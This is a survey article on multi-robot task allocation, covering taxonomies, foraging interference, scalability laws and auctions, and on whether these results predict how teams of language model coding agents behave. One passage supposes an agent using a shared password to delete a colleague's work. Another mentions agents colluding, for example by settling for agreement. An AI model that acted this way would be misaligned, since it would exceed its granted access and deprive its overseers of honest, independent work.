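# Task allocation in multi-robot systems and what it predicts about teams of language model agents

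## What is task allocation, and how is a team of language model agents like a team of robots?

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team does which task, and when. Robotics researchers took it up in the 1990s, when laboratories began to run several mobile robots in one room and had to decide which robot would fetch which object. Programmers who use language models now face what looks like much the same problem. They start several copies of a model on one body of code, give them a list of jobs, and need a rule for which copy does which job. The robotics literature offers three decades of proofs and measurements, but it is less clear how much of it applies to language models, because the robots in those experiments ran fixed programs, took no instructions in English and had no access to anyone's passwords.

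### Tasks, utility and the assignment problem

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, established much of the field's vocabulary. They define a task as a subgoal that the team must achieve to reach its overall goal and can achieve independently of the other subgoals. They call this independence a strong assumption, and the example below shows how an ordinary software project violates it.

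Utility is the estimated value of having a given member do a given task, net of cost. For a robot, it is the expected quality of the result minus the expected cost in resources such as battery power, or zero if the robot cannot do the task or the cost would equal or exceed the quality. Suppose robot A can map a building with a quality of 20 at a cost of 10, and robot B with a quality of 15 at a cost of 5. Both have a utility of 10, so it makes no difference which one gets the job. Utilities are estimates and sensors are noisy, so the "optimal" allocation is only the best one given what the team knows at the time.

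In the simplest case each robot does at most one task and each task takes one robot. Write Uᵢⱼ for the utility of robot i on task j and wⱼ for the priority of the task, and let αᵢⱼ be 1 if robot i gets task j and 0 if not. The problem is to choose the α's that make this total as large as possible:

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Uᵢⱼ wⱼ

The assignment with the highest total value may not give every robot the task it does best. Suppose two tasks have equal priority, and robot A is worth 10 on the first and 9 on the second, while robot B is worth 8 on the first and 1 on the second. A rule that repeatedly picks the highest-value remaining pair assigns A to the first task and B to the second, for a total of 11. Swapping the tasks raises the total to 17. A program that has all the values can find the best assignment quickly, even for hundreds of robots, and the robots can also find it by bidding for tasks in an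 auction.

### The taxonomy and its gap

Few real problems are that simple, and Gerkey and Matarić classify them along three axes. The first is whether a robot can do only one task at a time (single-task, ST) or several at once (multi-task, MT). The second is whether every task needs exactly one robot (SR) or some need several together (MR), as when a package is too heavy for one robot to carry. The third is time. In instantaneous assignment (IA), there is only enough information to assign tasks for the moment. In time-extended assignment (TA), there is information about the whole set of tasks, or about how new ones are likely to arrive, so the allocator can plan a schedule for each robot.

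A problem's class is a triple of these labels, and its difficulty depends on the class. The two-robot example is ST-SR-IA, which has fast exact solutions. With more tasks than robots it becomes ST-SR-TA, which is strongly NP-hard, so no known method reliably finds the best schedule without the computation growing explosively as tasks are added. Tasks that need several robots are hard even without a schedule, because the allocator has to evaluate whole groups, and a group that lacks one necessary tool has no value however good its members are. Multi-task robots were uncommon in 2004, when most mobile robots could do little besides move around.

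The scheme leaves out ordering constraints, where one task must wait for another. It also assumes that each utility is independent of the others, and Gerkey and Matarić give a case where that fails. Robots hauling goods must each choose a road, and the value of a road to one robot depends on how many others have taken it. (Roboticists call the work lost to such crowding interference.) Korsah, Stentz and Dias surveyed the following decade of work in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (2013) and concluded that interrelated utilities and constraints had become too important in realistic problems to leave out. Their own scheme, iTax, has four levels, based on how much the utilities depend on one another. At the first level, the utilities are independent. At the second, a task's value depends on what else the same robot does. At the third, it depends on what the other robots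 do, and at the fourth, it also depends on how the team breaks the work into parts.

Both schemes are still in use. *Local Solution Repair for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery* (2026), a robotics paper from November, classifies its problem as ST-SR-TA with no dependencies. That choice is common and convenient, but it leaves out dependencies, the feature that matters most for software work.

### Teams of language model agents

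A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. A language model agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can open files, run commands, look at the results and carry on. The loop can be very simple. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a loop made of a few lines of script that restart Anthropic's model Claude each time it finishes a session. Sixteen of these agents worked on one shared code repository and wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

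No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, and if two tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. An agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. In robotics terms, this is self-assignment, where team members choose their own tasks. Nobody specified the utility of any task. Gerkey and Matarić hold that every autonomous allocation system estimates utility somewhere, so here the estimate must be part of the model's judgement of what to do next, which is hard to inspect.

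Commercial products give the same idea more structure. Anthropic's manual *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature of its coding product that was still experimental, and off by default, in October 2026. One session is the team lead, a language model agent that starts the other sessions and directs them. Each of these teammates has its own context window, the stretch of text a model can take into account at once. Teammates do not receive the lead's conversation history, so their information about the job comes only from the lead's messages, the project files and their own investigation.

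A shared list marks each task as pending, in progress or completed, and the software stops agents from claiming a task that depends on an unfinished one. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate can claim the next available one when it finishes its current task. A file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task at once. Teammates can also write to each other directly through a mailbox. They may work on the same files, and Anthropic warns that two teammates editing one file will overwrite each other's work.

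With one exception, teammates also start with the lead's permission settings, and if the user has switched off permission checks for the lead, they are off for the whole team. Teammates load the same configured connections to outside tools and services, so a team may reach those services through one person's credentials. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the equivalent manual for its coding agent Codex, describes a tighter arrangement in which a parent agent starts the others, waits for them and merges their results. By default, it runs at most six at a time. These helpers also inherit the parent's access limits, although the user can restrict an individual helper to read-only access.

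Such systems are no longer unusual. In March, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these tools closely, listed seven coding products that had some form of them, including Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. On November 10, Khandelwal announced in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* that several people can join one project in the code editor Cursor, each directing a coordinating agent. Until then, such systems had served one person.

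Some researchers have already compared software agents with robots. Gerkey and Matarić expected their taxonomy to apply equally well to software agents. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) treats the division of work among language models as a multi-robot task allocation problem. In its simulations, defenders guided by language models' decisions guard a region against intruders. They divide the work through a central commander, by auction, or by each choosing for itself. When each agent chooses its own best task, several can choose the same one.

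### A backlog of ten tasks

Suppose a small web shop needs the following work, and each task takes one agent one hour.

| No. | Task | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the database tables | – |
| 2 | Write the login service | 1 |
| 3 | Write the billing service | 1 |
| 4 | Write the search service | 1 |
| 5 | Build the account page | 2 |
| 6 | Build the invoice page | 3 |
| 7 | Fix a date-format bug | – |
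| 8 | Update the installation guide | – |
| 9 | Speed up the test runner | – |
| 10 | Test the whole site | 4, 5, 6 |

Each agent works on one task at a time and each task needs one agent, so the problem is single-task and single-robot. It is also time-extended, because there are more tasks than agents and the whole list is known. If the last column were empty, the problem would be ST-SR-TA in Gerkey and Matarić's scheme. Because that column has entries, the problem instead falls under the extension by Korsah and colleagues, which covers cases where the value of one member's task depends on what the others are doing.

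One agent needs ten hours to finish the job, and two need five. Three need four hours, and so would thirty, because tasks 1, 3, 6 and 10 must be done in sequence. Finishing in four hours also requires looking ahead. Tasks 1, 7, 8 and 9 are all open at the start, and they look equally good when considered one by one. If three agents begin with 7, 8 and 9, every other task has to wait for task 1, the database, and the job takes five hours. Claude Code's rule for self-assignment, which is to take the next task that is free and unblocked, permits either outcome.

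The table does not show all of the dependence. The agent that wrote the login service still has it in its context, so it will probably build the account page with less work than an agent that hasn't seen the code. If login and billing both require changes to one configuration file, giving billing to a second agent is less useful while the first is working on login. An allocator that scored the ten tasks separately would miss both effects.

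Robot studies usually start with tasks already defined, whereas the lead of an agent team has to divide the work into tasks, and that division can determine whether a team is useful at all. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel on hundreds of separate failing tests, but got stuck on the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Progress resumed when Carlini used an established compiler for most of the kernel's files and the agents' new compiler for a random remainder, so that the agents could work on different bugs in different files.

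### Same goal, different goals

So far, every member of the team has had the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of groups of AI systems by whether the agents share a goal. Miscoordination is failure among agents that do, and it can happen even when each agent is perfectly competent. Hammond and colleagues showed this with two models that had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, the models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. They failed in 31 of 40 after one was trained on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left.

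Conflict is a failure among agents with different goals that leaves some of them worse off than necessary and nobody better off. For example, two people's agents might each reserve the only test server all day, just in case. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, such as the standard example of sellers who keep prices up together. A team with a single owner can also collude. Anthropic suggests having five teammates try to disprove each other's explanations of a bug, and the exercise is worthless if they settle for agreeing.

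Robot allocation research mostly assumes that the robots share a goal. One laboratory or company owns them all and adds their utilities into one total. Even in an auction, where each robot buys the task that profits it most, the bidding is a way to compute the best assignment for the team. A single user who starts several agents on one job is in roughly the same position, and Hammond and colleagues consider this the most likely way for common-interest settings to arise. Cursor's shared projects already fit this assumption less well, since an engineer and a designer may want different things from the same code. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating, while conflict and collusion may get worse. If they are right, the robot results apply most directly to miscoordination, the problem that better models are most likely to reduce.

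### Four ways for a prediction to hold

To test whether robot teams predict how teams of language model agents behave, we need to specify what is being predicted. A robot result can correctly predict the direction of an effect, for example that each added member contributes less than the one before. It can also predict the shape of the curve, meaning whether output levels off, as in the ten-task backlog, or peaks and then falls. Other results can predict which remedy works, such as giving each member its own territory, or what kind of failure occurs, such as two members doing the same job. These predictions should be judged separately, because success on one is weak evidence for the others.

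The direction of an effect is the easiest thing to predict, so a theory deserves the least credit for getting it right. Anyone who has watched six people edit one document could guess that a seventh will help less. Predicting the shape of the curve is more impressive, because many different curves slope the same way. A remedy can carry over from robots to agents even when the curve does not. For example, a lock on a task list stops duplicate claims in a team of any size. Predictions about the kind of failure need the most care, because they can be correct but badly incomplete. A theory of crowding in doorways might predict every clash over a shared file, but not that an agent would use a shared password to delete a colleague's work.

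## How does performance change as more robots share a workspace?

Most of what roboticists know about crowding comes from one laboratory task, foraging, in which robots search an enclosure for small objects called pucks and carry each one to a place called home. The task stands in for jobs such as clearing mines or cleaning up a toxic spill. A single robot can do all of it, so researchers can measure the effect of adding more robots by counting the pucks delivered.

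Robots collecting pucks usually get in one another's way most near home. The pucks are scattered across the floor, but every robot has to bring them to the same spot, and robots that arrive together block one another. In *Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers*, Goldberg and Matarić (1997) defined interference as the time robots spend colliding and used it to compare control programs.

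### What it costs to keep robots apart

In *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks*, Goldberg and Matarić applied the idea to four real robots collecting pucks in an 11-by-14-foot enclosure with home in one corner. They ran five trials of each program, ending each trial when 14 of the 27 pucks were home, and mapped every collision. When four identical robots worked independently, collisions were concentrated next to home, so the researchers wrote two more programs to reduce collisions there.

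One of these programs used rank to let only one robot deliver at a time. A robot that had found a puck stopped, listened on its radio for about six seconds, broadcast a request to deliver, and waited about ten seconds more. It went ahead only if no higher-ranking robot was also requesting to deliver. In the other program, which used territory, three robots searched and dropped their pucks at a line in front of home, while the fourth shuttled between the line and home.

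| Program | Time to finish | Collisions | Share of time spent avoiding | Distance, all robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 549 s | 16.4 | 27% | 475 ft |
| Rank | 1,081 s | 12.6 | 22% | 623 ft |
| Territory | 1,447 s | 20 | 32% | 1,227 ft |

Both new programs reduced the collisions near home, but neither made the team faster. Ranking cut the total number of collisions by about a quarter and nearly doubled the time, because robots holding pucks stood still while a superior finished. Territory came out worst on every measure in the table. It had about half as many collisions per second as the independent program, but its trials went on for so long that the total was higher. Goldberg and Matarić discarded it. They recommended ranking where collisions could wreck the equipment, and independent robots where time or battery power matters most. A designer who looked only at interference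 would have picked a program that took twice as long. With just four robots, there may also have been too little crowding to repay the cost of preventing it. (The robots broke down in nearly every trial too, which is a separate limit on team size.)

A larger simulation suggests when the trade-off is worthwhile. In *Interference Reduction Through Task Partitioning in a Robotic Swarm*, Pini, Brutschy and colleagues studied a form of bucket brigade, in which robots pass objects along a chain instead of each carrying its own all the way. Harvesters brought objects to an exchange zone, and storers took them from there to the nest. Because robots handed objects over directly, they often had to wait for a partner. Each robot drew a random waiting limit at the start and switched roles whenever it exceeded that limit.

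Pini and colleagues ran teams of 1 to 40 robots in two arenas of equal area, one with a nest 1.6 metres wide and the other with a nest 0.4 metres wide, 50 times for each setting. With the narrow nest, robots that carried their own objects all the way did better in teams of up to 13. In larger teams their output collapsed, and robots that passed objects along a chain did better. With the wide nest, carrying all the way was better for every team smaller than 33. Pini and colleagues explain the difference by adding up the time lost to collisions and handovers. As a team grows, robots collide more but wait less to hand over objects, because a partner is more likely to be nearby. The chain helps only when it saves more time in collisions than it adds in waiting, which in these experiments required a bottleneck that every robot would otherwise have to enter.

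Most teams also don't seem to need strict chains. Shell and Matarić (2006), in *On foraging strategies for large-scale multi-robot systems*, simulated hundreds of very simple robots running one program that could be adjusted from free roaming to a full bucket brigade. Settings surprisingly close to free roaming, with a little arbitration added, could improve both performance and reliability.

Communication can also add to crowding. In *Communication strategies in Multi-Robot Search and Retrieval*, Rybski, Larson and colleagues gave four real robots a lamp each. A robot that noticed a target while its gripper was full stopped and lit its lamp for 10, 20 or 30 seconds to attract help. By the researchers' estimate, mean interference time rose from about 1 second to 6 and then 14 as the signal got longer, because the lamp drew robots to the same place. No signal length made the team significantly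 faster than it was without signalling. Finishing times appeared to vary less when the robots signalled, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

Two robots that steer away from each other can get stuck, each cancelling the other's move. The simplest remedy is random noise. Arkin and Balch's method pushes a robot away from anything it is about to hit and adds a small random element to its direction, so the two eventually slip past each other without needing a radio, map or ranking.

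### Contests over a blocked corridor

Keeping robots in separate areas doesn't help when they all need the same corridor. If the corridor fits only one robot, two that meet inside will jam until one backs out. Vaughan and colleagues (2000) borrowed a solution from animals, many of which settle disputes by displaying aggression instead of fighting. When two robots meet, each picks a level of aggression, and the one with the higher level goes forward while the other retreats. The robots share a goal and follow the same rule, so this "aggression" is only a way to decide which one backs out.

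Zuluaga (2005), in *Rage Amongst the Machines*, reports that the contests in that early work improved the team's performance, but no rule for choosing the level of aggression did better than choosing it at random. Most of the benefit apparently came from having some way to end the standoff, whichever robot won.

Zuluaga looked for a better rule for deciding which robot gives way, and based it on investment. In one version, the robot that had put more effort into its current task won. In another, the robot that had spent longer in the narrow stretch won, since a robot that has almost reached the far end loses the most by reversing. In simulations with six robots, these rules beat random choice only in some circumstances. The second also worked on real robots. Zuluaga notes that both rules go wrong when one robot far along a corridor meets a queue coming the other way. The single robot wins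 and the entire queue has to back out, because without communication the robots cannot tell a queue from a single opponent. Zhang and Vaughan later extended the best of these rules to dynamic teams of robots and reported the best performance yet on this task.

Contests also take time. Mitra and Shell's *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation* measured how much, using two robots 33 cm across in a passage about 53 cm wide. The robots bumped, backed off and bumped again, and the robot with more invested backed off less. Near either end of the passage, the right robot won quickly. In the middle of a long passage, the two had almost equal amounts invested, so the contest took longer and the wrong robot sometimes won. A fixed ranking worked better there because the lower-ranked robot left without a contest.

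Fixed ranking also failed in some of Mitra and Shell's simulations. The junior robot met the senior one every time it tried to cross, so it made no progress while the senior robot finished more than 15 laps. Total output can hide this starvation if the robots' work is interchangeable, but not if a task is assigned only to the junior robot. Mitra and Shell also tried letting a robot give up as soon as it began to lose ground. After a single bump, the robot wrongly predicted the outcome of the full contest about one time in ten. Waiting for more bumps made the prediction more accurate.

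### Eight methods and up to thirty robots

By the early 2000s, findings on large teams seemed to conflict. Rybski (1998) reported experiments with real robots in which each added robot, up to the fifth, improved performance, though by less than the one before. Fontán and Matarić had found that three robots performed best in their arena and that adding more made performance worse. In *A Study of Scalability Properties in Robotic Teams*, Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus set out to explain why some teams kept improving as they grew and others got worse.

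They simulated foraging with eight coordination methods and every team size from 1 to 30, running 100 trials per setting, or 24,000 in all. The field was about 5 metres square, with home in the middle. It held 40 pucks, half of them fixed and half moving at random. Each trial lasted nine minutes. The robots differed only in what they did when they came close to a teammate. In the table, a cycle is one time step of the simulator.

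| Method | What a robot does near a teammate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gothru | Passes straight through it, which only a simulated robot can do | Output rises all the way to 30 robots; 35.62 pucks with 10 |
| Stuck | Nothing | Peak of 20.94 pucks with 3 robots; 8.58 with 10 |
| Timeout | Nothing, until it has barely moved for 100 cycles; then it wanders for 150 | 8.7 pucks with 1 robot, about 2 fewer than the others |
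| Noise | Steers away, with a random element | Best real method up to 7 robots, then a steep fall |
| Aggression | Picks at random, every cycle, between pushing on and backing away | Peak of 30.84 pucks with 10 robots |
| Repel Fix | Backs away for 100 cycles, as does the teammate | Not significantly different from Aggression |
| Repel Rand | Backs away for a random time, as does the teammate | Not significantly different from Aggression |
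| Bucket Brigade | Drops its puck for the teammate and backs away | Levels off near 12 pucks in large teams |

Every method that a real robot could use had a critical team size, beyond which more robots collected fewer pucks. How bad this got depended heavily on the method. A lone robot collected roughly 11 pucks, so three robots with no coordination did about twice as well as one, and ten of them did worse than one. Ten aggressive robots did almost three times as well as one. (Another passage of the same study puts the peak for uncoordinated robots at four instead of three.)

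Even the Gothru robots, which could pass through one another, had diminishing returns. There were only 40 pucks, so a team that had already collected 35 could gain little from another robot. The shrinking benefit of each new robot was therefore partly due to a shortage of pucks, and only the fall in total output is clear evidence of crowding.

To explain the fall, Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a broader definition of interference than Goldberg and Matarić's. Robots using the Aggression method never collided, so they did not interfere under the old definition, yet adding more of them still reduced output. The new measure counts all the time a robot spends dealing with real or imagined collisions, including steering and replanning beforehand and recovering afterwards. Under this definition, a robot can even interfere with itself. A lone Timeout robot lost about 1,000 cycles per trial because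 it mistook its slow approach to a puck for being stuck.

Across all team sizes, the correlation between this measure and output averaged -0.94. Total output typically peaked when the average robot had lost between 1,500 and 2,500 cycles. The measure also explained why the best method changed with team size. Noise caused very small losses in small teams, but these grew exponentially beyond seven robots. Losses from Aggression were high even in small teams but grew only linearly.

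That correlation was likely to be high anyway, because a robot cannot collect pucks while it is avoiding a teammate. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Rosenfeld and colleagues removed the single home base and counted a puck as delivered the moment a robot picked it up. They kept the field, pucks and team sizes the same and ran another 21,000 trials with seven of the methods, leaving out Bucket Brigade because it no longer made sense. The decline disappeared for every method, and interference was minimal. The change also removed the journey home, so the result does not prove that crowding around the home base caused the whole decline, but it does show that 30 robots in a room are not necessarily too many.

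In a second task, robots had to find the way out of a room 1.5 metres square, through an exit wide enough for one, and the clock stopped when the first robot got out. As in foraging, all the realistic methods reached a point where extra robots slowed the escape, at 5 robots for Repel Fix and 10 for Noise. When Rosenfeld and colleagues doubled the sides of the room and widened the exit, adding robots always helped. The methods ranked differently than in foraging. The repelling methods had been among the best there but were poor at finding the exit.

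Choosing one coordination method in advance is risky, so Rosenfeld and colleagues combined methods. In foraging, a robot tried Noise when a teammate came within two robot radii and switched to Aggression if the gap shrank to one radius. Robots using this combination collected significantly more pucks than robots using either method alone. In the exit task, combining Noise with Timeout removed the critical team size. In *Adaptive Robot Coordination using Interference Metrics*, Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus later used the interference measure to adapt coordination while the robots were working.

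The same study also mentions a simulation closer to software, in which Shehory and colleagues modeled thousands of package-delivery agents that did not compete for physical space. Extra agents eventually stopped helping much, but they never reduced the team's total performance. If this holds generally, a team's critical size depends mainly on whether its members compete for a shared resource, and software agents have a critical size only to the extent that they compete for one.

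### A model of foraging with interference

Experiments can find the number of robots at which performance peaks in one arena, but predicting that number for another arena requires a model. *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* (Lerman and Galstyan, 2002) presents one that tracks the average number of robots in each state instead of individual robots. A robot is searching for a puck, carrying one home (homing) or avoiding a collision, and after avoiding a collision it resumes what it was doing.

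In simplified form, the number of searching robots, Nₛ, changes as follows:

dNₛ/dt = − αₚ M Nₛ − αᵣ (N − 1) Nₛ + Aₛ/τ + Nₕ/τₕ

N is the size of the team, M the number of pucks left and Nₕ the number of robots heading home. Aₛ is the number that have interrupted a search to avoid someone. The constants αₚ and αᵣ are the rates at which a robot comes across any given puck or teammate, τ is the average time it takes to avoid a collision, and τₕ is the average time it takes to get home. The two negative terms are searchers that find a puck and searchers that meet a teammate. The two positive terms are robots that return to searching after avoiding a collision or delivering a puck. Each of the other states has a similar equation. For the interrupted searchers it is:

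dAₛ/dt = αᵣ (N − 1) Nₛ − Aₛ/τ

Once the flows balance, this rate is zero, so Aₛ = αᵣτ(N − 1)Nₛ. If homing robots lose time in the same way, then the number of robots doing useful work at any moment is:

N / (1 + αᵣτ(N − 1))

Suppose a robot meets any given teammate once every 100 seconds and loses 5 seconds each time, so that αᵣτ is 0.05. Ten robots then do the work of 6.9 robots that never meet, and 20 do the work of 10.3. As more robots join, total output keeps rising but never exceeds the work of 20 robots that never meet, and output per robot keeps falling. Lerman and Galstyan found the same pattern for a simplified task in which robots collect pucks but do not take them home.

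When the robots also have to deliver the pucks, Lerman and Galstyan's model has an optimal group size, above which the group collects less in total. Total output falls only if each robot's losses grow faster than the number of its teammates. Crowding around home can cause this, because a delayed robot stays longer in the busiest area and delays others. A smaller room or a slower way of avoiding collisions will therefore lower the optimal group size.

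Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg state the equations' two assumptions in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*. A robot's next action must depend only on its current state, not its history, and the team must be large enough, or the trials numerous enough, for the average to be a good guide. They cite close matches in groups as small as ten ants and in simulations of 16 to 24 robots. A later model of the same kind, in *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021), agreed closely with large simulated swarms when the density of robots stayed constant. In the least favourable arrangement of objects, it followed the trend but some of its values were wrong. Constant density also requires the floor to grow with the team, which does not happen for most crowded teams.

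### Amdahl's law and the Universal Scalability Law

Computer engineers have a formula of the same form for processors that share a job. Amdahl's law, named after a 1967 argument by Gene Amdahl about the limits of parallel computing, gives the speedup of N processors over one:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1))

Here a is the fraction of the work that has to be done serially. Replacing a with αᵣτ gives the foraging expression above. A queue for a shared resource and a run of unavoidable serial steps have the same effect on the curve, which rises steeply and then flattens toward a ceiling of 1/a.

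In the backlog of ten one-hour tasks for a web shop, four tasks had to follow one another, so a is 0.4 and Amdahl's law correctly implies that no team can work more than 2.5 times as fast as one agent. Under the law, even a huge team only approaches this limit, but three agents could reach it exactly by doing the other six tasks while the chain of four was in progress.

Amdahl's curve never turns down. Neil Gunther added a term in 1993 that makes it do so, and the result is the Universal Scalability Law:

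C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The constant a now stands for contention, the time members spend queueing for shared resources, and b stands for the work of keeping members consistent with one another. A team of N has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if every member has to stay up to date with every other, this work grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

To find the peak, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by N. The bottom becomes:

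(1 − a)/N + (a − b) + bN

Output is highest where this expression is lowest. The middle part does not depend on N. The first part shrinks as the team grows, because members share the work, and the last part grows, because they have more colleagues to keep up with. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − a)/N² = b, so the critical team size is:

N = √((1 − a)/b)

Take a = 0.05 and b = 0.005. The peak is at √190, or about 14 members.

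| Members | Amdahl's law (a = 0.05) | Universal Scalability Law (a = 0.05, b = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 6.90 | 5.26 |
| 14 | 8.48 | 5.47 |
| 20 | 10.26 | 5.19 |
| 30 | 12.24 | 4.41 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Ten members produce 96% of what fourteen do, so if members cost money, the best team size is well below the critical size. The team size at the peak depends almost entirely on b. Removing all contention raises it only from 13.8 to 14.1, whereas cutting b to a quarter doubles it. But b is hard to estimate from small teams. With three members, the two laws in the table differ by less than 3%, which is too small to detect in a noisy experiment. By 30 members, one predicts nearly three times as much output as the other. Extrapolating from a test of three members therefore may not show whether output will level off or fall as the team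 grows.

### From processors to swarms

Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, compare these laws with results from robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots without a leader. The curves look alike. In earlier work Hamann had fitted swarm results with a different formula:

performance = a N^b e^(cN), with c below zero

These constants are unrelated to those in the scalability laws. The factor N^b represents what robots gain by working together, and the exponential represents interference. Performance peaks at N = −b/c. Hamann applied the formula to foraging, collective motion and group decisions. *Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012) fits a version of it to Lerman and Galstyan's foraging data and uses the fitted constants to predict how efficiency per robot falls as the group grows.

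A good fit of this kind is weak evidence about causes, because a formula with three free constants can follow almost any curve with one hump. Hamann and Reina similarly criticise all these laws, including Gunther's, for matching the observed output without explaining how the members' behaviour produces it. The laws also have trouble with very large teams. The swarm formula and the Universal Scalability Law both predict that output approaches zero as N grows, but in Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulations it fell and then levelled off, at about 4 pucks for the worst methods and 12 for Bucket Brigade.

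Hamann and Reina's alternative models individual encounters. At any moment a member is working alone, interacting with others or blocked. Seven rates govern the moves between these states. For example, two members working alone can meet and start to interact, and a blocked member can block one that is interacting. No member moves directly between working alone and being blocked, because every jam begins and ends with an interaction that takes time. Total output depends on how many members are in each state. With suitable rates, the model reproduces any of the earlier laws as a special case. A model with seven rates is even easier to fit to a curve than one with three constants, so its advantage is that each rate describes a kind of event that an observer could count directly.

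### Teams that do more than their numbers suggest

In some tasks, doubling a team more than doubles its output. Hamann and Reina collect several examples of these superlinear gains. Three robots that link themselves together can cross a gap that would stop any one of them. In the stick-pulling task, it takes two robots to pull a stick out of its hole. Some swarms can travel towards a beacon that a lone robot could not find with its limited sensors. A single robot gets nothing done in such cases, so the team's output cannot be expressed as a multiple of one robot's.

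Computer scientists long doubted that superlinear speedup was possible, since one processor could in principle simulate many by taking proportionally longer. Hamann and Reina answer that a new member usually adds more than labour. Each added processor brings its own fast memory, and once the whole job fits into the combined memory, it no longer has to wait for slower storage. An added robot also brings extra grip and a wider base. They think that a unit that added only labour could not produce superlinear gains. The job also has to stay the same size, because no team could cross a gap that widened with each robot that joined.

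Gunther's law can describe superlinear gains if a is negative, meaning that members help one another more than they queue. With a = −0.1 and b = 0.005, five members do the work of about seven, but output peaks at 15 members and then falls. Small teams can therefore be an exception to diminishing returns, but there is still a critical team size as long as coordination overhead keeps growing with the number of pairs. Ordinary foraging offers no superlinear gains because one robot can already do every part of the job, so the foraging results are a poor guide to tasks that need a combination of abilities no single member has.

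### Allocating robots by each task's curve

If tasks have different curves, an allocator has to decide how many robots each task should get as well as which robots to send. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025) give a method for this in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*. Checking every possible division of the robots quickly becomes infeasible, so their algorithm builds up the allocation by comparing what an additional robot would contribute to each task. They prove that this allocation is the best possible when every curve is concave, which roughly means that each new robot adds less than the last or does harm.

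The mission fails if any one task fails, so its score is the product of the results of all the tasks. The value of a robot's contribution therefore depends on the proportional improvement it makes to a task. Raising one task from 0.60 to 0.66 is worth more than raising another from 0.90 to 0.96, although both gains are 0.06.

In one test, simulated robots had to judge whether a floor had more black tiles or more white ones. Each robot saw only part of the floor, and the group went with the majority. If robots that are each right 60% of the time vote independently, the majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and accuracy levels off near 100% as more robots join. When the simulated robots could get in each other's way, accuracy instead followed the Universal Scalability Law and eventually declined as the group grew.

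The best allocation can put more robots on easier tasks than on harder ones. In an example with 24 robots and four floors, it was 11, 9, 3 and 1, with the largest groups on the easier floors. On a very hard floor, a robot might be right only 52% of the time, and going from one robot to three raises that to just 53%. Adding those two robots to an easier floor helps more. In a much larger swarm, the results on the easy floors are already close to certain, so the best percentage split shifts towards the hard floors.

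The method needs a central program that knows every task's curve in advance. It also assumes identical robots, tasks that do not affect one another and no reassignment once work has begun. It does not cover the superlinear cases, because their curves are not concave at the start. It also assigns every available robot to a task, even if all the tasks are past their peaks and it would be better to leave some robots idle. Knowing the curves is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed thousands of trials to draw theirs, and the curves changed whenever they altered the coordination method or the width of an exit.

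## How do robots divide work by auction?

An auction can assign tasks without a central program that knows what every robot can do. Each robot calculates the resources a task would require and broadcasts the total as a bid, usually a single number, without sharing the details of its position, battery and tools. A simple rule then determines the winner. Robots can bid on tasks one at a time or in groups, and this choice largely sets how far the result can fall short of the best assignment.

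### From announcement to award

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the method for a network of computers that work on one problem without shared memory or a central controller. The computer that auctions a task is the task's manager, and the computer that takes it on is the contractor. A contractor can split its task and auction the pieces, becoming their manager.

Smith's main example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its computers have sensors, and others have the processing power to interpret the signals. A processing computer that needs signals acts as a manager and announces who may bid (computers with a sensor, in a given area), what the task is, what a bid must contain (the bidder's position and types of sensor) and when bidding closes. Managers and sensor computers choose each other, each by their own criteria. Each sensor computer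 waits until just before the deadline, then bids to the nearest manager it has heard from. The manager then picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors.

Gerkey and Matarić (2002), in *Sold!*, built a version for physical robots called MURDOCH, which reduces each bid to one number. Suppose the task is to drive to a certain spot and pick up an object. The auction has five steps:

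1. Announcement: a program acting as auctioneer broadcasts the task, along with a formula for computing bids. It addresses the message to any idle robot with the right equipment, not to robots by name.
2. Bid: each eligible robot applies the formula to its own sensor readings. Here the bid could be the straight-line distance to the object.
3. Award: after 1.5 seconds the auctioneer compares the bids and gives the nearest robot a contract for a limited time.
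4. Execution: the winner does the task in whatever way its own program specifies, and the losers go back to listening.
5. Monitoring: the auctioneer checks progress and renews the contract at intervals. If progress stalls, or the robot fails to acknowledge a renewal, the contract runs out and the auctioneer can offer the task again.

The time limit matters because a robot that has broken down may be unable to report it.

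In one test, seven robots and a desktop computer with an overhead camera worked for about three hours while a program introduced tasks at random, such as tracking an object or pushing boxes to the edge of the room. The team completed 49 tasks, and robots left twelve times to recharge. The auctions and renewals took 3,791 messages averaging 36 bytes, a tiny fraction of what the radio network could carry.

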